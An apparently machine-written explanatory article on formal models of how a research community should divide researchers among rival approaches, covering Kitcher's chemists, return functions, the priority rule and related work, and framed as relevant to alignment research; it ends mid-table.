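# Models of how a research field should divide its effort among rival approaches, and what they imply for alignment research

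## Why a field may want some researchers on the less promising approach

The division of cognitive labour is the way a research community spreads its people over rival approaches to the same problem. An approach can be a theory, a method or a whole research programme. Philosophers of science have built formal models of this division, many of them starting from the one in Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). They use the models to study which split gives a community its best chance of success, and whether researchers who each decide for themselves will come close to it.

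Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers follow several rival approaches without knowing which will work, and a fairly small number of funders and companies decide where much of the effort goes. Some people in the field worry that too much of it has gone to approaches that would all fail for the same reason. But the philosophers who built the models had older sciences in mind, and the standard example comes from eighteenth-century chemistry.

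### The chemists at noon

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory, according to which burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's "new chemistry", which explained burning by oxygen, had replaced it. Kitcher reasons that if evidence decided the matter, the balance of evidence must have tipped at some moment in between, and he invents one. In his example, just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment that reverses the two figures. The chemists are all rational and so hold the better-supported theory, which means the entire profession changes sides once the news has travelled.

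Kitcher asks how this would look to a "philosopher-monarch", a planner who can assign scientists to theories and wants the community to reach the truth in the end. The planner would think it a bad bargain. The evidence moved by two hundredths and the whole workforce moved with it, so that at no time did anyone give the slightly weaker theory a serious trial. With the odds so nearly even, the planner would rather have had some chemists who were slower to see which theory was ahead. (It is also not obvious who, in such a community, would have been developing the new chemistry before noon.)

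Later in the paper he puts the planner's preference into a formula. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the first and second theory are true, with q₁ + q₂ = 1 and q₁ the larger. If everybody works on the first theory, the community gains a value u₁ when that theory is true and loses the same amount when it is false, so the expected value is (q₁ − q₂)u₁. Suppose the community instead gives each theory enough people for a fair trial. The dispute is then over once one theory has overcome its known difficulties and the other has not, an outcome with a smaller value u₂. An unresolved dispute counts as zero. If a true theory that gets its fair trial overcomes its difficulties with probability p, and a false one never does, dividing the workforce is the better plan when

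p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

For the chemists at noon, the gap between q₁ and q₂ is 0.02. Suppose resolving the dispute is worth half as much as having backed the true theory from the start. Then the planner should divide the chemists if p exceeds 0.04, even if a true theory would probably fail to clear up its difficulties in time. With the evidence at 0.9 against 0.1, the gap is 0.8, and no value of p is high enough at that valuation. So the formula supports division more strongly the closer q₁ and q₂ are. It does favour unity in one respect, because it counts a community united behind the true theory as a complete success and leaves out the chance that the work stalls.

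Precise degrees of support like 0.51 are a fiction, but Kitcher replies that his argument doesn't need them. Even if support is a range instead of a number, he says, a planner could still want a minority of researchers to stay with a theory whose whole range lies below one half.

### Continental drift, and the trouble with hindsight

Kitcher's second example, a historical one, is Alfred Wegener's proposal that the continents move. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had seemingly rigorous demonstrations that the forces needed to move them would be impossibly large. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Wegener's idea anyway. Kitcher suggests that this distribution of effort was better than one in which they too had given up.

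The example is persuasive in hindsight because geologists accepted in the 1960s that continents move. People remember the stubborn minorities that turned out to be right and forget the others. But Kitcher also gives the example of Joseph Priestley, who kept defending phlogiston in the 1790s, when only a handful of chemists still did. He was wrong, but on this view it was still "no bad thing" that somebody gave the old theory every chance. A minority can be worth having because it tests a theory, whether or not the theory survives.

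Du Toit's case is harder to justify with the formula than the chemists' case. If the geophysical arguments were as strong as they seemed, the two probabilities were far apart, and the formula then tends to favour unity. But the formula omits a consideration in du Toit's favour. A handful of dissenting geologists takes very little away from the majority's work, yet u₂ is the same whether the minority is half the field or a few people.

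Kitcher argues that calling both camps equally reasonable does not solve the problem. If the evidence left both options open, the geologists should have divided much more evenly than they did. If the evidence favored du Toit's opponents, the actual split was closer to what the community needed, but this was because du Toit made what looks like an irrational choice.

### Kuhn's version of the problem

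Kitcher credits the problem to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five things that scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists share these criteria, but each is imprecise and they can conflict. Kuhn's own example is the choice between the oxygen and phlogiston theories. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Two competent chemists could disagree about which success mattered more.

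Many philosophers had hoped for a rule that would give everyone the same verdict from the same evidence. Kuhn thought such a rule would do harm. Mayo-Wilson quotes the key passage in *Discussion Questions*, a sheet of questions on Kuhn and Kitcher. Kuhn observes that before a group accepts a new theory, some researchers have tested it by working within it while others worked within its rival. That can happen only if rational people can disagree. If they all followed the same algorithm, they would not disagree, and everyone would switch theories together. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, describes the disagreement Kuhn defends as a form of communal bet-hedging.

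The idea has a root in Kuhn's postscript to the second edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1970). Kuhn writes there that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory-choice" and concludes that the community of specialists, more than any individual member, makes the effective decision. *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2012) traces the argument to this postscript, ranks it among Kuhn's most profound, and regrets that it has been neglected.

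Kuhn and Kitcher agree that a community can need disagreement, but they differ on where it has to come from. For Kuhn, it arises because scientists share values that are loose enough to be applied differently. That works while the evidence is mixed, but it leaves nobody working on the weaker theory once all the criteria favor its rival. Nothing in Kuhn's account ensures that scientists disagree by the amount their community needs, either. Mayo-Wilson asks whether Kitcher would accept that scientists must value different things in order to pursue different theories. Kitcher would surely reject this, since he claims that a community may want people on a theory that everyone, by one common standard, reasonably judges to be inferior.

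### Believing a theory and working on it

A natural reply is that the chemists could all *believe* the better-supported theory while some of them *worked* on the other one. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, and a planner surely cares about who works on what.

Kitcher accepts the distinction but doubts that it solves the problem. Presumably it is rational to believe the better-supported theory because one wants true beliefs. But someone who wants only her own beliefs to be true has the same reason to work on that theory, since developing a doctrine that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. The distinction explains how a chemist could work on a theory she disbelieves, but she has no reason to do so until one takes account of what other chemists are already doing.

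A researcher can have good reasons to pursue a theory she thinks is currently behind, even if she ignores what her colleagues are doing. Lichtenstein explains that Laudan judged whether a theory deserves pursuit by how quickly it is solving problems, so a theory can be behind today and still be the better one to join. Lichtenstein adds other grounds, such as the importance of the questions a theory addresses and the quality of its methods. Lichtenstein also argues, from cases in astronomy, geology and genetics, that many apparent disputes over which theory is best are really about which is most worth working on.

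Those reasons still do not produce the right division of labour. If all the chemists agree on which theory is improving fastest, they will all move to it at once, just as they would if they were choosing the best-supported theory. If they disagree, the field will divide, but in proportions set by their differences of judgement.

### The individually rational split and the best one

Kitcher makes the mismatch exact by defining two distributions of researchers across rival approaches. The *individually rational distribution* results when each researcher takes the approach they rank highest. For most of the paper, he assumes that everyone ranks the approaches in the same way, so this distribution puts all the researchers on one approach. The *community optimum* is the distribution that gives the community its highest chance of reaching its goal. Researchers would also agree on this distribution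 in advance if each cared more about what the community eventually finds out than about having personally chosen the right approach.

In his example, a community of chemists wants to know the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so they all use it. But only model-building could have worked, so they never find the answer.

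Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten chemists using crystallography would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the structure, seven would have a 45 per cent chance, and three building models would have a 20 per cent chance. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances can be added. With seven chemists on crystallography and three on models, the community has a 65 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent if all ten use crystallography.

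But if each of the ten chemists asked only which method is more likely to get the answer, none would join the three. A chemist could compare the methods on their general merits, compare her chances if she were the only person working, or look at where her colleagues are and ask which group would be more likely to succeed with her in it. Kitcher shows that each of these ways of choosing can lead away from the best split. He resists removing the discrepancy by defining a rational chemist as one who chooses whatever is best for the community's chances, because that would build a demand for altruism into the word "rational", which philosophers had not traditionally done.

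The two distributions are sometimes the same. In the simplest version of the model, a split is more likely to be best when the field has many researchers, when adding researchers to an approach quickly raises its chance of success, and when the weaker approach is not much less promising than the stronger. A small field whose approaches all need many people may do best to put everyone on the most promising one. Whether a split is best depends heavily on how an approach's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it, which Kitcher calls its return function.

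### What a model like this can show

Nobody has ever observed a community of chemists like the one in the story, but a single coherent counterexample can refute the general claim that a community does best when each member follows the evidence. The algebra behind the example also shows which conditions it depends on. This is more informative than the intuition that variety is good, because the same algebra also describes cases where variety is wasteful.

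Kitcher's model cannot show that any actual field meets those conditions. Its researchers know how likely each approach is to succeed at every level of staffing. Kitcher defends this as the same kind of idealisation philosophers make when they assign numbers to the support for a theory. On his account, the exact probabilities stand in for the ordinary sense that too many people are working on something. This defence is fair as long as the aim is to show that a mechanism is possible. Advising a real field to move a tenth of its people requires estimates of the quantities the model takes as given, and evidence that researchers choose their work in roughly the way it assumes.

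Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, acknowledges that the models are all "extremely simple" and suggests that sociological and psychological data might test some of their main results. He also lists questions that no model can answer alone, such as how much projects overlap in the most successful communities and how scientists actually choose what to work on. The models also give no reason to trust existing arrangements. Kitcher thinks it would be very surprising if the institutions of science, which people built for other purposes in a different kind of society, turned out to be the best available.

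Weisberg sorts the models into three families. In the first, which Kitcher and Michael Strevens developed, researchers know the prospects of each approach and choose one in pursuit of a reward, such as the credit that goes to whoever makes a discovery first (the priority rule). The modeller then compares the resulting split with the best one. In the second, associated with Kevin Zollman, researchers learn from their own experiments and from the colleagues they are connected to, and the modeller examines whether a variety of approaches lasts long enough for the community to settle on the right answer. In the third, which Weisberg built with Ryan Muldoon, researchers search a landscape of possible approaches and discover the value of each only by trying it. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013), a review of all three, traces many of the benefits of dividing labour to differences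 among researchers, which are absent from Kitcher's model because its chemists are identical.

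## How the payoff to extra researchers decides the best split

In Kitcher's model of the chemists, n of the N workers use crystallography and the other N − n build models. Each method's return function is zero when nobody uses the method, rises as people join, and levels off towards a ceiling, which is the chance of success the method would have with unlimited labour. The ceiling is p₁ for crystallography and p₂, which is lower, for model-building.

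Besides assuming that the two methods' chances can be added, Kitcher simplifies by assuming that the chemists recognise a correct answer when they have one. He also assumes that the ratio between the two chances is the same over any period, which rules out a method that starts slowly and overtakes its rival later. Even the rule that adding people never hurts a method's chances has exceptions. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to Kitcher that if a method consists of watching sensitive animals, a crowd of observers will disturb them.

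The planner then chooses n to maximize the sum. The best n depends on the shape of the return functions, and Kitcher works through two shapes.

### When the first researchers add the most

Suppose a method with n people working on it has probability p(1 − e^(−kn)) of succeeding, where p is the method's ceiling and k measures how quickly the probability approaches p as people are added. With k = 0.05, each new person closes about 5 per cent of the remaining gap to p, so each adds a little less than the one before.

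With returns like these, the planner should move chemists from crystallography to model-building until one more person would add equally much to either. The next person adds roughly k·p₁·e^(−kn) to crystallography and k·p₂·e^(−k(N − n)) to model-building. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives Kitcher's optimum:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.05, the formula assigns about 55 of 100 chemists to crystallography and about 45 to model-building.

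| On crystallography | On model-building | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.68 |
| 55 | 45 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.73 |

Almost half of the possible gain comes from the first ten people to move, because crystallography hardly misses them. Near the optimum the exact split scarcely matters. (If both methods could succeed, independently of each other, the split of 55 to 45 would give about 0.61, which is still well above 0.50.)

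For a field of ten, the formula gives n = 10.1, which is more chemists than there are, so all ten should use crystallography. The tenth chemist adds 0.0155 to crystallography's chance of success, but would add only 0.0146 to model-building's as the first to try it. In general, the planner should divide the field only if kN is greater than ln p₁ − ln p₂, which here requires slightly more than ten chemists. A smaller field can be worth dividing if extra researchers raise each method's chance of success more quickly, or if the two methods are closer in promise.

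By the formula, crystallography's lead in staff is (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k, about ten people, whatever the size of the field. A community of 1,000 should therefore split 505 to 495, even though one method is much more promising than the other. The exact split matters little at that size, because both methods are so close to their ceilings that 800 to 200 does practically as well, provided both are properly staffed.

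### When an approach needs a critical mass

Kitcher doubts that the first few researchers always add the most. An approach may need instruments, shared techniques and people to check each other's work before it has much chance at all. His alternative is an S-shaped curve, adapted from the equation for the growth of a population. If M is the saturation point, beyond which more people make no difference, and x = n/M is the fraction of it that an approach has reached, the chance of success is

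p(3x² − 2x³)

up to x = 1, and p from there on. With a saturation point of 80, the first ten researchers bring an approach 4 per cent of the way to its ceiling. Ten people who join around the halfway mark add 19 per cent, and the last ten before saturation add 4 per cent again.

With this curve, whether to divide the field depends on a single comparison. Take two equally promising approaches and a workforce N that is smaller than M. Let y = N/M, and split it into parts a and b, so that a + b = y. Writing f(x) for 3x² − 2x³, a little algebra gives

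f(a) + f(b) = f(y) − 6ab(1 − y)

The left side is the field's payoff from dividing its researchers, and f(y) is its payoff from concentrating them, both as multiples of p. When y is below 1, the subtracted term is positive, so every division does worse than concentrating. When y is exactly 1, every division does equally well. When y is above 1, the planner can put M people on one approach, which is enough to saturate it, and the remaining N − M people add something by working on the other. Dividing therefore beats concentrating exactly when the workforce exceeds the saturation point.

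For example, suppose each approach has a ceiling of 0.4 and a saturation point of 80 researchers. With 50 researchers, putting everyone on one approach gives a 0.27 chance of success, and an even split gives 0.19. With 120, putting everyone on one approach gives 0.40, and an even split gives 0.68.

The same threshold holds when one approach is less promising, provided both have the same saturation point. Below it, even an equally promising rival isn't worth staffing, so a weaker one isn't either. Above it, some researchers have nothing left to add to the stronger approach and are more useful on the weaker one. Relative promise therefore affects how the planner divides a large field, but not whether to divide it. With diminishing returns, by contrast, a big enough gap in promise can justify putting everyone on the stronger approach in a field of any given size.

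The value of a small minority also depends on which curve applies. With diminishing returns, five model-builders in a field of 100 raise the chance of success by more than six percentage points. With the S-shaped curve, five people on the neglected approach in the field of 120 add less than half a point, while forty would add twenty. A few stubborn dissenters like du Toit are therefore good insurance if the first researchers matter most, but if the approach needs a critical mass, they achieve almost nothing unless others join them.

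With more than two approaches, the planner must also decide how many to staff. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) studies a similar problem, in which an organisation has a fixed pool of test subjects and a stock of untried ideas. The solution depends on the group size that gives the highest return per person. For Kitcher's S-shaped curve, this size is three quarters of the saturation point, or 60 people in the example. Suppose 240 researchers face six approaches, each with a ceiling of 0.15. Four groups of 60 have a combined 0.51 chance of success, while three groups of 80 or six groups of 40 have 0.45. A field can therefore be spread too thinly as well as too concentrated, and the best plan here leaves two approaches unstaffed.

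### What returns look like in practice

Nobody has measured a return function like Kitcher's, because that would require repeating work on the same problem many times with different numbers of people. But researchers have measured how the output of teams and fields changes with their size.

The evidence closest to an S-shape comes from Kenna and Berche's *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010). They used the grades that the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise gave to university research groups, weighted as in the English funding formula. In most subjects, the average quality of a group's work rose with its size up to a breakpoint, then rose much more slowly or not at all. They define critical mass as half the breakpoint, and describe groups below it as vulnerable in the long run. They estimate it at about 6 people in applied mathematics, 13 in physics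 and at most 2 in pure mathematics. For computer science they found three candidate values, from about 6 to 25, which they attribute to the field combining several disciplines.

These figures support only the lower half of Kitcher's curve. A group's total strength is its quality multiplied by its size. If quality stops rising at the breakpoint, the total still grows by a steady amount with each newcomer, so the data show an accelerating start but no saturation. Larger groups might also be better because good groups attract more staff. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but argue that it can't be the main cause, because it would not produce a breakpoint. A follow-up, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts had found no critical mass.

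In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) studied 398 UK life-science groups and found that doubling a group's size went with only about 48 per cent more papers, which seems to be the opposite pattern. But they traced this to the group's leader, who contributes more than anyone else and whose share shrinks as the group grows. When they fitted a curve with the same exponential form as Kitcher's, it was almost straight, with about ten papers over five years plus two for each additional member. The fitted rate, 0.0065, is so low that a group would need more than a hundred members to get halfway to the ceiling, and the largest group had 31. Size explained less than a fifth of the variation in output.

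*Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a review, found little agreement among studies about returns to scale. Of the 42 studies that it assigns one verdict each, 15 found increasing returns, 9 diminishing returns, 7 constant returns and 3 an optimum at a medium scale, while 8 were unclear.

An approach usually has many teams working on it, so evidence about whole fields should be more relevant. Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out as

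(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. The exponent λ, which is what matters for Kitcher's problem, measures the returns to having more people work at the same time. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate or obstruct each other's work. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns, with an average λ of around 0.2, so doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 15 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which projects how much AI could accelerate research, uses a λ of 3/4, which raises that figure to 68 per cent.

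The data may not be enough to close the large gap between 15 and 68 per cent. Erdil and colleagues explain that it is often unclear whom to count as research input. For computer chess, the input could be the few people who build the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. They report that in many practical cases no measure of input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect.

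Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, suggest why returns might diminish even if good ideas never run out. In their model, a researcher can either add one step of new knowledge or catch up with a colleague who knows more. If everyone can see who is ahead and only those at the front try to innovate, a field of N researchers advances at a speed of about √(2N/π). Quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed, because people in a larger field spend more of their time catching up. About 8 per cent of actions are innovations in a field of 100, compared with about 0.8 per cent in a field of 10,000.

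This result is theoretical, but Nunn and colleagues note that it fits Chu and Evans's finding that larger fields progress more slowly per researcher, even when equally mature. According to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers and found that as a field grows, it becomes harder for new work to challenge the established canon.

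So the evidence for diminishing returns is better for fields than for teams. Even so, Kitcher's exponential curve may be wrong for a whole approach. His return function gives the chance of solving a problem, and that chance can have a threshold even if each added researcher speeds up progress by less than the last. At the speed in the model of Nunn and colleagues, 100 researchers advance about 80 steps in ten units of time, and 50 researchers about 56. If the solution lies 70 steps away, a united field will probably reach it in that time, while two separate halves will probably both fall short, although together they take more steps.

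### Choosing between theories when time is short

Kitcher uses the S-shaped curve again for the harder problem of rival theories, where a community can work successfully on a theory that turns out to be false. His condition for dividing the chemists of 1787 was p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the leading theory and its rival are true, u₁ is the value of having united behind the true theory, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the dispute. The right-hand side is the expected value of uniting behind the leading theory.

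The left-hand side is the value of dividing. The dispute ends in favour of a theory if that theory is true, its own researchers clear up its known difficulties, and the other theory has had enough people to show what it could do. Let p₁*(n) be the chance that n researchers clear up the difficulties of the leading theory if it is true, and p₂*(N − n) the same for its rival. The expected value of dividing is then

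q₁·p₁*(n)·u₂ + q₂·p₂*(N − n)·u₂

If the workforce is more than twice the saturation point, the planner can staff both theories fully, and both chances reach their ceiling. Kitcher sets both ceilings to p, and q₁ and q₂ add up to 1, so the sum reduces to p·u₂. A smaller field can't staff both theories fully, so the short form of the condition does not apply to it.

Urgency lowers u₂ relative to u₁. A community that divides its people learns which theory is right, but has done less to develop that theory by the time it finds out. This matters little if the community can take its time. If the theories have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and p is 0.5, dividing is better when u₂ is more than 40 per cent of u₁. But if the community needs a usable result by a certain date, and settling the dispute would leave little time to apply the winning theory, u₂ might be only a quarter of u₁. The planner should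 then concentrate everyone on the leading theory and accept a 40 per cent risk that it is false.

But this conclusion depends on Kitcher's assumption that the loss from backing a false theory equals the gain from backing a true one. If the loss were 1.5 times the gain, uniting would have an expected value of zero in this example, and any chance of settling the dispute would justify dividing. A wrong answer to an urgent problem may do great harm, in which case urgency no longer clearly favours concentration. The case for uniting also weakens if both theories may be false. If their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, with a 0.2 chance that neither is true, uniting has an expected value of zero even when the loss equals the gain.

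Kitcher assumes that a false theory never overcomes its difficulties, so any dispute that gets settled is settled correctly. This makes dividing researchers between theories look better than it is. In a footnote, he acknowledges that clever researchers can keep a false theory looking plausible. A divided community could then keep arguing for a long time or accept the false theory.

### Odds that nobody knows, and people who differ

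All of these calculations use success probabilities that no planner has. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) object that it is hard even to say what these probabilities mean. They can't be frequencies, because a community attempts a project only once. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that they can't be objective chances between 0 and 1 either. Phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain chemical reactions, so its chance of success was always 0, and the chance for those who took DNA to be the molecule of heredity was always 1. The probabilities can then only be bets, which will differ between scientists.

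Muldoon and Weisberg then simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, with each scientist rewarded for what she adds to her project's chance of success. When everyone knew the return functions and what everyone else was doing, the group divided as the theory predicts. They then gave each scientist her own estimates of how easy the projects were, which were right on average. When the variance of the estimates was small, 1 per cent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, and when it was sixteen times as large, 7 per cent did. Limiting what the scientists knew about each other had a larger effect. The scientists were placed at random on a surface 35 units across, and each could see only what others within a certain range were doing. Seeing everybody required a range of about 24 units. When the range was 12 or less, most scientists chose the easier project,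 which was the wrong balance for a field of that size. When it was below 7, nobody worked on the harder one.

These results count against the idea that researchers will find the best split by themselves, but not against Kitcher's optimum. A planner can still calculate an optimum from bets, though it will only be as good as the bets. In the example with 100 chemists, a planner who had the two methods the wrong way round would put 45 on crystallography and 55 on model-building, which would lower the chance of success by less than one percentage point. Mistaking the shape of the returns, on which the evidence is mixed, can do much more harm. If a planner divides the field of 50 evenly because she expects diminishing returns, when each approach needs 80 people for saturation, she reduces the field's chance of success by about a third.

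Kitcher also assumes a fixed workforce, which he admits is unreasonable because fields compete for people and retraining takes time. The assumption matters most for approaches that need a critical mass of researchers. A field that grows from 50 researchers to 120 passes the point at which it should stop concentrating on one approach, but by then its members have trained in that approach, which was the right choice at the time.

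He also treats researchers as interchangeable, although he lists differences in talent and interest among the things a better model should include. In data from Cook and colleagues, group leaders seem to contribute more than postdoctoral researchers, who seem to contribute more than doctoral students. A planner therefore needs to consider who is moved as well as how many. Moving ten people whose skills suit the neglected approach could slow the dominant one very little, while ten students without an experienced leader may achieve less than the formula predicts.

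### When researchers must also invent the approaches

Kitcher's chemists choose from a list of methods that already exists. The philosopher Rogier De Langhe drops this assumption in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014). He argues that new theories come from the same labour that develops old ones, so a community that puts everybody on existing theories will eventually stop making progress, however well it divides people among them.

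In his model every scientist makes one contribution per round, either to an existing theory or to a new one. The expected value of contributing to a theory is

(A + 1)^α / (P + 1)

where A is the number of scientists now working on it and P is the total number of contributions it has received so far. The top of the fraction grows with A because a larger group can specialise and build better tools, and α sets how strong this benefit is. The bottom grows with P because earlier contributors have already taken the easier and more interesting questions. A brand-new theory has no workers and no contributions, so its value is always 1. Scientists choose at random, with probabilities proportional to these values.

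While a theory is gaining adherents, each one makes it more attractive to the next. Once most of the community has joined, A stops rising but P does not, so the value of further contributions falls. As long as that value stays above 1, a scientist who leaves to start a new theory will have trouble attracting others. When it drops below 1, a new theory is the better prospect, and each departure makes the old one even less attractive. If ten scientists all stay with one theory, this point comes after about forty rounds when α is 2.5, but in the second round when α is 1.

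De Langhe compared this community with others in which a fixed share of the scientists always explores new theories. With 1,000 scientists, 100 rounds and α at 2.5, the community that adjusts did better than one with any fixed share from 0 to 100 per cent. A community without explorers began well and then ran out of worthwhile questions. One made up entirely of explorers kept growing but never gained from specialisation. When α is small, so that working together brings little benefit, a community does best if everybody explores. De Langhe suggests this may be why fields without textbooks, standard methods or specialised tools are organised so differently from those that have them.

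The model gives a reason to change the division of labour over time, which Kitcher's single calculation can't provide. It is weaker evidence that communities will escape an exhausted theory. The cycle is inevitable in the model because P can grow without limit while A can't exceed the size of the community. Every new theory also starts with the same value, so an explorer never spends years on an idea that turns out to be worthless. If most new ideas were worthless, leaving an old theory would be riskier, and the best share of explorers could well be smaller.

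## Credit for being first and where it sends researchers

No planner tells real chemists which method to use. Kitcher therefore imagines a second community of chemists, who want to find the structure of the molecule only because whoever finds it wins a coveted prize. These "ruthless egoists", as he calls them, may still divide themselves between crystallography and model-building much better than the high-minded chemists, who all chose the more promising method.

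### The prize as a lottery

Kitcher assumes that when a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win the prize. Let P₁(n) be the chance that n chemists using crystallography find the structure, and P₂(N − n) the chance that the other N − n find it by building models. Each crystallographer then wins with probability P₁(n)/n. Kitcher compares this to holding a ticket in a lottery that may never pay out. A chemist wants a lottery that is likely to pay, but also one with few other ticket holders. She gains by switching to model-building if

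P₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > P₁(n)/n

where the extra 1 is the chemist herself. A split is stable when nobody on either side can improve her chance by switching alone.

With diminishing returns, the stable split is easy to estimate if both methods have enough people to be near their ceilings, p₁ and p₂. The chances of winning are then about p₁/n for a crystallographer and p₂/(N − n) for a model-builder. Setting them equal gives

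n* ≈ p₁N/(p₁ + p₂)

so prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the promise of the two methods. The estimate is good only if model-building really does get close to its ceiling with the people it attracts. Kitcher's condition for this is that e^(−k·p₂N/(p₁ + p₂)) is much smaller than 1.

For the earlier example of 100 chemists, with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.05, the estimate is 62.5 people on crystallography. The term in the condition is 0.15, so model-building would still be 15 per cent short of its ceiling. This makes model-building a little less attractive, and the exact stable split is 66 people on crystallography and 34 on model-building. The community's chance of success is then 0.73, which is less than one percentage point below the optimum, compared with 0.50 if everybody used crystallography.

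The stable split has eleven more crystallographers than the planner would want, because a chemist who joins a group takes most of her chance of the prize from her colleagues. The 66th crystallographer has a 0.7 per cent chance of winning, but adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance that crystallography succeeds. As a model-builder she would add almost 0.3 points, but she stays in crystallography because switching would slightly lower her own chance of winning.

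This matters little in the example but more in a small field. Thirty chemists with the same two methods would split 27 to 3, while the planner would want 20 to 10. The prize would then secure only about half of the possible gain. The prize also fails to draw researchers to long shots. If the ceiling for model-building were 0.05, the planner would still assign it 27 of the 100 chemists, but none would choose it. A lone model-builder would have about half the chance of winning that she would have as one of a hundred crystallographers.

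Kitcher finds a similar result for rival theories. If scientists want to be remembered as early champions of whichever theory wins, and the theories have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a field of 100 scientists will settle at 60 to 40. No split is better, as long as 40 people are enough to give the weaker theory its full chance. But Kitcher assumes here that the field is already divided, and a field that starts out united may not divide at all.

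### How a field gets stuck

The difficulty arises when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers. If the 100 chemists and the ceilings stay the same, but both methods have Kitcher's S-shaped return function with a saturation point of 30, any split with at least 30 people on each method is optimal and gives a 0.8 chance of success. One of these splits, 63 to 37, is also stable.

But suppose all 100 chemists start on crystallography. Each has a 0.5 per cent chance of the prize. A chemist who leaves alone to build models has a 0.1 per cent chance, because one person can hardly get the method started. So nobody leaves, and the community's chance of success stays at 50 per cent. Each chemist is making her best available choice, but all of them would have a better chance of the prize if they split 63 to 37.

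If six chemists move together, each has a 0.52 per cent chance, slightly more than before. A seventh can then raise her chance from 0.53 to 0.59 per cent by joining them, and others follow until the field reaches the stable split. Before the seventh joins, though, any one of the six would do better by going back to crystallography while the other five stayed, and the five would then be worse off than when they started. In a group of seven, no one would gain by going back alone.

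Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory, where several people move at once if the head switches methods and the graduate students have to follow. He concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. A funder who pays for several posts at once could have the same effect. But the laboratory has to be large enough. If the saturation point were 60 instead of 30, a group would need more than 30 people before its members gained by moving, and the largest group in Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker's sample of UK life-science laboratories had 31.

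Communities risk getting stuck when their approaches need many people compared with the number available. Kitcher says that communities get stuck when they are too big, which is a little misleading, because his formula makes the saturation point a fixed fraction of the community, so approaches in a bigger community need more people. If the saturation point instead stays at 30, size helps, because with more than about 510 chemists, crystallography is so crowded that a chemist who leaves by herself improves her chance. In a community of 100, nobody is willing to leave alone if the saturation point is 14 or higher.

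### Why reward only the first?

Kitcher's argument works for almost any prize that people have to share, but science has a more unusual way of giving credit, called the priority rule. The first person or team to make a discovery gets the recognition, through prizes, promotion or having something named after them, and those who come second get little or nothing (Romero 2017, *Novelty vs. Replicability*). This rule leads scientists to quarrel over who discovered something first, as Newton and Leibniz did. The sociologist Robert Merton documented in 1957 how common these quarrels are.

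One economic argument for the rule is that scientists can't sell a finding once they have published it, so recognition gives them a reason to produce findings and share them. That explains why science rewards discoverers, but not why a chemist who finishes a week late should get almost nothing for the same work. Strevens offers an explanation in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of allocating people and resources to research programmes, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well in certain situations.

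Strevens considers races in which the first discovery greatly benefits society and the second adds nothing. Once the chemists know the structure of the molecule, finding it again by another method is of no use. He compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their own programme's chance of success. Marge already divides the field, because the most promising programme gains less and less from each newcomer. But it gives full credit for work on a programme whose success may come too late to matter. Under the priority rule, only the winning programme earns credit, which its members share in proportion to their contributions. This makes the stronger programme more attractive than it is under Marge, since it is less likely to lose the race.

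The chemists' example illustrates the difference if both methods can now succeed, independently of each other, and are equally likely to be first when both do. With diminishing returns and the same figures as before, the splits are as follows.

| What earns a chemist the reward | On crystallography | On model-building | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to her method's chance (Marge) | 55 | 45 | 0.611 |
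| The same, but only if her method is first | 56 | 44 | 0.611 |
| An equal share of the luck if her method succeeds | 66 | 34 | 0.609 |
| The same, but only if her method is first | 71 | 29 | 0.604 |
| *Planner's best split* | 58 | 42 | 0.611 |

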